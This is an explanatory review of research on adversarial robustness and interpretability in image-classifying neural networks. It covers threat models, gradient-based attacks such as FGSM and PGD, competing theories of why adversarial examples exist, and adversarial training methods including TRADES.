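# Research agendas for robust and interpretable deep learning

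## What do robustness and interpretability mean for a neural network?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog", through many successive layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers. An automatic procedure then sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, by repeatedly correcting them using examples, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. A network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it reaches those answers. Researchers have measured robustness longest in networks that label images, and most of the basic vocabulary comes from that work.

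### Training, testing and the gradient

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and computes a score for every class. It outputs the class with the highest score.

To build an image classifier, engineers collect a training set of images with correct labels. They also define a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels low scores. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To reduce the loss, engineers repeatedly move every weight a small step against its slope, across the whole training set.

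The same calculation works on the input. With the weights held fixed, each pixel value has a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value alone rose slightly. Attackers use this input gradient to find damaging changes, and interpretability researchers use it to find which pixels matter.

A network can do well on its training images by memorising them, so researchers test it on a held-out test set of images that played no part in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Using this figure to predict how the network will do in use relies on the assumption, stated in *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source in the same proportions. In the lecture slides *Robustness and Interpretability*, the computer scientist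 Aleksander Mądry calls this picture "the Big Lie" of supervised learning, since the inputs a model meets in use do not come from the distribution it trained on.

CIFAR-10 is one of two image collections that recur throughout the research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Experiments on images this small need little computation, which is much of the reason for the collection's popularity.

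ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them against categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 the full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the subset for the annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and, according to ImageNet's download page, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image in the classification task has a single correct label, a simplification that critics have since questioned.

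In the *VanillaBench* comparison (Bunzel, 2026), the best ordinary models reach a clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

### Ordinary change and deliberate attack

*A.I. Robustness*, a 2024 survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues that summarises around 370 papers, found robustness ill-defined across the literature. Ben Braiek and Khomh offer a usable definition, under which a deployed model is robust if input changes within a specified range do not push its performance below a tolerated level. A claim of robustness must therefore specify both the range of changes and the tolerated level of performance. A model that supports clinical decisions has to meet a much stricter performance requirement than a spam filter.

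The changes are of two broad kinds. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a traffic-sign reader trained on pictures from a mild climate may be used in snow, or a diagnostic model may be given scans from a different make of machine. These inputs aren't chosen to cause mistakes, so average accuracy is a sensible measure. Researchers collect shifted images, or blur and darken existing ones, and count how many the model still gets right.

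An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Robustness to such inputs concerns the worst case, so averages are nearly useless for measuring it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it at once. The worst case also interests people who are not worried about attackers, because if a determined adversary cannot make the system misbehave, chance probably won't either.

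Robustness to synthetic changes, the computed pixel edits that include adversarial ones, is poor evidence of robustness to shifts that arise naturally in photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reported that the first was at most weakly predictive of the second.

### What the attacker may do

Robustness is only meaningful relative to a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model. Without one, anyone could make a classifier fail by replacing a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. They argue that without a threat model, no experiment could properly contradict a claim of robustness.

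Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attacks, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

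The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under a given measure of distance. Most work uses one of two such measures.

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may alter every value in the image, each by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. Here the attacker has a total to spend and can spread it thinly or concentrate it.

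*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, adopted its attack budgets from earlier work, and they have become standard: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. On brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift one value in a CIFAR-10 image by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each (2.3 steps out of 255). An attack that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so a model's result under one measure cannot be read as its result under the other.

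Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. An image $x$ with true label $y$ counts as a success only if the model answers $y$ for $x+\delta$ for every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack may still cause the model to misclassify some of those images. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

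The bottom row of that leaderboard in April 2026 shows why the field needs to measure both clean and robust accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0%, meaning that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could make it misclassify every test image.

Small budgets of this kind define attacks narrowly, as the people who use them mostly acknowledge. Mądry's slides include an image whose predicted label changes from "revolver" to "mouse trap" after a rotation and a sideways shift, a change that is large in ℓ∞ norm but trivial to a human viewer. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters, because the altered program only has to keep doing its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend small budgets as a precise test. A model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing it does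 not establish safety against them.

### The discovery, and why many tiny changes add up

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates early instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers showed that altered inputs could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image classification had the same weakness, and coined the term "adversarial example". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method that year, using gradients to search for changes that would fool a classifier. In some of Szegedy's examples, people could not tell the altered picture from the original. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, even those with different architectures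 or training images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear arithmetic is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the extreme complexity of deep networks.

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "ship" and a negative one means "truck". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a certain image scores +0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every one of these changes pushes the total down by 0.0314 × 0.01, or roughly 0.0003, which is nothing. But there are 3,072 of them and they all push the same way, so the total falls by

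$$\varepsilon \, m \, n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The score drops to −0.46 and the ship becomes a truck.

If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each change, and the size stays the same, the changes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero and the typical shift is $\varepsilon \, m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.017, which leaves the score very near +0.5. The attacker's changes shift the score 55 times as much as is typical for random noise of the same magnitude. This ratio grows with the number of pixel values. With four times as many, and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift quadruples and the typical random shift doubles.

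Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. If the argument carried over, an attacker should be able to fool a deep network just by computing the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, keeping only its sign, and moving every value by ε in that direction. They called this the fast gradient sign method. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with ε set to 0.25, which left the digits legible, the method made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Networks trained on digits with random noise of up to the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images, much as the coin-toss calculation would suggest.

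Linearity may not be the cause in deep networks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported measurements that contradict the assumption.

### What counts as an explanation

Interpretability research tries to make a network's decisions understandable to people. The word covers three rather different products.

Explaining a single decision means saying why the model gave a particular output, such as labelling a picture a ship. A common method is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the score, often using the input gradient described above. Another is to fit a simple model that approximates the network near one input, then interpret the simple model instead.

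Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation inside a network. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally or uses to decide, and try to work out how they combine. A finished explanation might be that some units respond to circles near the bottom of the image, later units combine these into something like a wheel, and that raises the score for "truck".

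A person can, at least in principle, understand a model built to be readable by inspecting it directly. A decision tree, for example, is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow by hand. Ben Braiek and Khomh also include linear models in this group, and note that people adopted deep networks because they perform better than both.

The first two products can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. For example, a saliency map that highlights the hull of a ship looks convincing whether or not the hull determined the model's output.

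A person can inspect every weight in a model and still not see what it relies on or how easily it will fail, as another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of them. An attacker needs the pattern of plus and minus signs in the weights, which did not look to a human observer as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. Adding that pattern to the images at a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

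### Why researchers study the two together

Suppose that nearly every ship in a training set floats on blue water. A network that detects hulls and a network that detects blue water will both do well on the training images and on a held-out test set from the same source. Clean accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, although only the hull detector will recognise a ship in dry dock.

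Robustness research tests whether a network's answer survives changes to the picture, such as removing the water or letting an attacker tint the background. Interpretability research looks for the evidence the network used. Both are ways to check whether the network is right for reasons that will hold elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the existence of adversarial examples that classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the "true underlying concepts" that determine the label.

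Robustness and interpretability are also linked in practice. Mądry argues that failures are easier to diagnose, and so to counteract, in a model that people can interpret, and that work on robustness can in turn inform interpretability. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey, even lists adversarial examples among the methods of interpretation, because a successful attack reveals a weakness in how the network decides. But an attack explains little, since it shows that the answer depended on something a person would ignore without identifying what it was.

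## Why do accurate networks fail on slightly changed inputs?

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear arithmetic inside networks. Others have since looked for the cause in the training data, in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and in how little of the image a network uses.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

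*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks exploit real information in the data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label. Some of these patterns, such as backgrounds and textures, are easy to see, but others are so faint that a small change to the input reverses them. Training does not favour a visible tail or pair of ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

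Their definitions cover the case of two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if the agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make to each image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

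Suppose a feature $f(x)$ averages +0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 on any image. If the label $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.3, so the feature is useful. Under attack that average drops to −0.2, and the feature indicates the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature.

To test whether networks rely on such features, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10.

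1. They trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They took each training image, say a dog, picked a target class, say cat, and altered the pixels very slightly until the network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person it looks like a dog with the wrong label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with the correct labels.

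If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them and done no better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. In one version of the experiment, the target class was random, so a picture's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every dog was labelled "cat". The visible content was then misleading, because a network that learned the shape of a dog would classify the dogs in the test set as cats. The experiment also covered a cut-down version of ImageNet.

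| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed target as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns instead. It used a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers alter the training images to fool the network as it learns. For each original image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer held nearly the same values as it did for the original. A new network trained on the resulting images, without attacks, had good accuracy on unaltered images and some accuracy on attacked ones. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the new network had almost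 no robustness.

*Distill* published six comments on the paper, three of which concern the relabelling experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack towards "cat" also shifts the visible, robust features slightly towards cat. With random targets, those features carry no competing information, so a network could learn from the shift. Goh trained a linear model on only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test images, so robust features explain some of that result, and perhaps more than a linear model can detect. On the fixed-target set it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. The network's 43.7% on the fixed-target set is therefore better evidence than its random-target result, although it is less striking.

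Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on those images and labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace interpreted both results as distillation, in which one network's knowledge passes to another through its outputs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the term but replied that only features that work on ordinary images could make a distilled network accurate. Their reply is also supported by a difference between the set-ups. Wallace's labels came from the first network and so carried information about it, whereas in the fixed-target version a simple rule sets the labels,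 so only the altered pixels can carry information from the first network to the second.

In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that fool one network while keeping ten others correct. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack with the same budget of 8/255 fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attack's images. The resulting network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the images came from the standard attack. So some adversarial examples contain nothing that another network can use.

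Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule classifies them robustly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where the two colours are −1 and +1. A standard network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by shifts of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The cause here is overfitting, since the network's decision boundary had to bend sharply around each mislabelled image.

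Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that those that do would remain after the bugs were fixed. Nakkiran's attacks even support their explanation of why an attack on one network often works on another. Engstrom and colleagues had trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the kinds that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's images fit this trend, since other networks learn nothing from them and are not fooled by them.

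It is less clear how real the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them with methods that learn from images without labels. Robust features worked nearly as well as natural images, but non-robust features were hardly usable, which suggests that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels. People can also make sense of some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would choose and did much better than chance on most of the adversarial images they saw.

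### Is some vulnerability unavoidable?

A group of theorems suggests that better data, or training that reduces overfitting, would not fix these failures. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any region that fills no more than half of the space has nearly all of its volume close to its edge, so a short step can move almost any point out of the region.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a statement about classifiers. Treat an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by a change of ℓ2 length at most ε is at least

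$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(This version includes a later correction to the published exponent.) $U$ is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over the whole cube. For a uniformly distributed class, $U=1$, and at least 85% of images are vulnerable to changes within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A budget of 1 raises that minimum to 99%, even though opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 images are 55 apart. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming instead that a smooth function generates the images from random numbers.

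These theorems hold for every classifier, and a person sorting photographs is a classifier too. Yet the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Either photographs break the assumptions, or the guarantee only starts at changes large enough for people to notice. (Nobody can compute the gradient of a person, so human vision has not faced the same attacks. Still, the gap is very wide.)

The argument's weak point is $U$. Photographs of cats are not spread evenly through the cube, since nearly every point in it is coloured static. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised a version of this objection early on, that the argument does not apply to natural images if they sit deep inside their class regions. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions, and noted that their bound is weak for ℓ∞ attacks,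 the most common kind.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how concentrated real classes are. They fitted a box around all the images of a class, after adding many rotated, cropped and filtered copies to make the calculation possible. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$. $U$ is then at least about $e^{0.80 \times 3072}$, a number with more than a thousand digits, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. Two images of pure random noise are typically only 22.6 apart, so the formula guarantees nothing at realistic values of ε. Larger images do not help, because the measured concentration grew with resolution.

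This is not enough to make robust classifiers possible, because the classes must also lie far enough apart, which is much harder to check. Whether attacks get easier at higher resolution depends on how the change to the image is measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and found that the average squared change per pixel value needed for attacks to reach a 90% success rate kept falling as the images got larger. For one adversarially trained network on the seed images, it fell about thirtyfold. But the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length of the change in that example rose by about 13%. It remains open whether the fall in the per-value change comes from geometry, from the images or from the design of the networks.

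### More data, more parameters, or more of the image

Other theorems allow robust classifiers but show that they can be harder to learn. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) summarises the gap as a factor at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is about 55, ignoring constants. The proof covers ℓ∞ attacks on data drawn from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Photographs don't follow such distributions, so the 55 is not a forecast, but the result still suggests that extra data should help robustness more than it helps clean accuracy.

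Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put the price in parameters, meaning a model's weights. Their theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small $L$ means that small changes to an image have small effects. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples closely,

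$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images, each with $d = 3{,}072$ input values. A model with one parameter per training image has a Lipschitz constant $L$ of order 55 or more. Reducing $L$ to order 1 takes $p = nd$ parameters, or about 154 million. On this account, ordinary networks are fragile partly because they have too few parameters to fit their data smoothly.

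The theorem applies when some labels are noisy and the model fits them more closely than the noise warrants, much as Nakkiran's network did with its black and white squares. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* later proved a version without this condition, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further kinds of data, including examples that depend on one another.

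For real images, the formula is best read as a scaling rule. The explicit bounds divide the square root by at least 512, so the 55 above becomes about 0.1 before other terms shrink it further. Using the number of pixel values as $d$ is also doubtful, because photographs of one class vary in far fewer directions, and a smaller effective $d$ means that fewer parameters are needed. The theorem shows that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but it does not establish whether large ones will.

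Gao, Lu and colleagues at the University of Iowa (2024) attribute this failure to the trained network itself. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, published at ICLR in 2026, they compared networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. The idea, which goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), is that two classes may differ in many ways. A network that separates them correctly may respond to only a few of those differences, so an attacker has to alter only those few.

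The size of the effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction the network responds to and the straight line from one class to the other. If the network's output changes at a steady rate, an attacker needs only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the change that would defeat the ideal classifier. At 80 degrees, that is 17%. With random data in $d$ dimensions, the angle approaches a right angle as $d$ grows, and the network has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the achievable robustness. In the simplest case, with $d = 3{,}072$, the ideal classifier withstands changes of length about 39, while the length the network withstands stays constant as $d$ grows.

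The main theorems rest on strong assumptions: the inputs are Gaussian or random mixtures of plus and minus ones, the networks are linear, and the network outputs exactly the right values on every training point. The results for non-linear networks are approximations that hold near a given input or when gradients keep a similar size along the way. The ideal classifier in the comparison picks the class of the nearest known example. This works well for well-separated random points, but two photographs of the same dog can differ more in pixel values than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat.

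The detailed checks used linear networks with $d = 12$. Across 18 runs, the theory predicted that an attacker would need on average 0.328 of the ideal classifier's tolerance, and the measured average was 0.365. Gao and colleagues left out of these averages two other fully accurate runs, which did not behave as the theory assumes. In one such run, the prediction was 0.07 and the measurement was 0.78. Gao and colleagues also report agreement for ImageNet networks. "Root cause" still seems too strong for such theorems, and the group's own short version is more carefully titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

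Ziqing Lu said in a University of Iowa statement (2026) that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". Gao and colleagues argue that a so-called non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, which a robust classifier would need to keep. As evidence that the data alone isn't the cause, they cite work in which networks trained only on robust features still failed under stronger attacks. This result weakens the companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, whose robust accuracy, like any such figure, was an upper bound.

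### Regions that fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked a different question: which images, out of all possible ones, does a network call a cat? For a class $c$ they collect every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9,

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. $D$ is the number of pixel values. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient, adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 0.9.

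They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and $D$ if every direction varies equally. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$.

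The region of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while the actual photographs in a class spread over about 10. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similar figures, which were no lower for a meaningful prompt than for gibberish. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels as "cat" a vast number of images that no person would. If the cat region reaches almost everywhere, some part of it lies close to any photograph of a dog.

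A toy model makes the last step precise. Replace the region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the cube, whose radii have root mean square $R$. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

Salvatore and colleagues drew radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. For $d = 10$, the first term is $3062/6 \approx 510$, and the second is zero because $\sqrt{10/6}$ is about 1.3, which is less than $R$. The ellipsoid is then about as far away as another random point, whose expected squared distance is 512. For $d = 3{,}060$, the first term is $12/6 = 2$ and the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2 \approx 11$, which total about 13. The formula understates the distance when the radii are uneven because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The simulated figure at full dimension is nearer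 50.

Even so, a squared distance of 50 means a change of length about 7, while an attack that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a length of only 1.74. The toy model therefore explains why regions get closer, but it leaves them too far away for such an attack to reach. In real networks they get even closer, with the measured squared distance from random noise to the region falling from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

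The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70%. The more robust the network, the fewer dimensions its regions had, although nobody had trained them to reduce that number. The most robust network had a ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of photographs. Samples from a standard network looked like static, as did those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, but most samples from robust networks still looked like noise.

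This correlation cannot show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training may produce both robustness and smaller regions, by separate routes. Fragility may also raise the measured dimension through the sampling method. When a region lies very close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples are nearly the original noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072 whatever the network. With a robust network, the search travels further, which leaves more room for the samples to become alike. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search travelled. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also affects the two kinds of network differently. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on ordinary test images, but robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even when correct, so for them the threshold selects inputs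 more extreme than most photographs.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process and can all be true. The data contain faint predictive patterns, ordinary training picks them up, and the network's near-linear arithmetic lets an attacker reverse them easily. Overfitting, as in Nakkiran's network, adds a second source of fragility, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives a reason to expect when small models fit noisy labels. Feature compression would also produce the regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured, because when a classifier responds to only a few directions, the set of inputs it accepts extends along nearly all the rest. Superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons, is another possible cause and is compatible with any of the other explanations.

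Human vision and the measured concentration of image classes both count against the claim that these failures are strictly inevitable. The claim that they have a single root cause is also hard to reconcile with the other explanations. Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on fragile features would not explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks, and Gao and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the network. Ilyas and colleagues can reply that changing only the training images changed the network's robustness.

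An experiment that directly changes the dimension of networks' class regions would be more informative than another correlation. Researchers could train otherwise identical networks on the same images, with a penalty on that dimension and no attacked images, and then test them with attacks designed for those particular networks. If robust accuracy rises as the dimension falls, the geometric account gains the causal evidence it lacks. If the dimension falls and the networks remain just as easy to fool, low dimension is a by-product of adversarial training. In that case, researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment with the new networks' adversarial examples. If a fresh network trained on those examples still learns to classify ordinary photographs, that would point to non-robust features. If it learns nothing, that would point to bugs of the kind Nakkiran built.

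## How far has training on attacked images got?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns to label attacked images correctly, has worked better than other defences. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 75% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. That record has moved little since 2024, and the larger recent gains have come from training on web-scale collections of bigger images.

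### Attacking and training in turn

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the most damaging allowed version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: given an image $x$ with label $y$, find the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the engineers' problem, which is to choose weights that keep even that loss low. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), on which Mądry and colleagues built their training method in 2017. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps of size $\alpha$:

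$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection, written "proj", trims any change that exceeds the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used common settings: ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

Suppose one pixel value is 120 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 123. If the loss rises with that value, the first step moves it to 125 and the second to 127. A third would move it to 129, which is 9 from the original and one more than the budget allows, so the projection puts it back to 128. The attack changes all 3,072 values at once and recomputes every slope after each step, so some values reverse direction.

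The engineers then hold the attacked image fixed and move each weight a small step against its slope, as in ordinary training. Changing the weights makes the old attack out of date, so the next batch of images needs a new one. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the network forward three times. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the equivalent of 27 forward runs for an adversarial step, including 21 to build the attack.

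Their recipe includes a refinement called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It splits the loss into a term for clean images and a term for how much an attack can change the network's answer:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked image, so it classifies both correctly. The first term of the loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. With $\beta = 5$, the second term is 5 × 0.226, about 1.13, so most of the loss comes from the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

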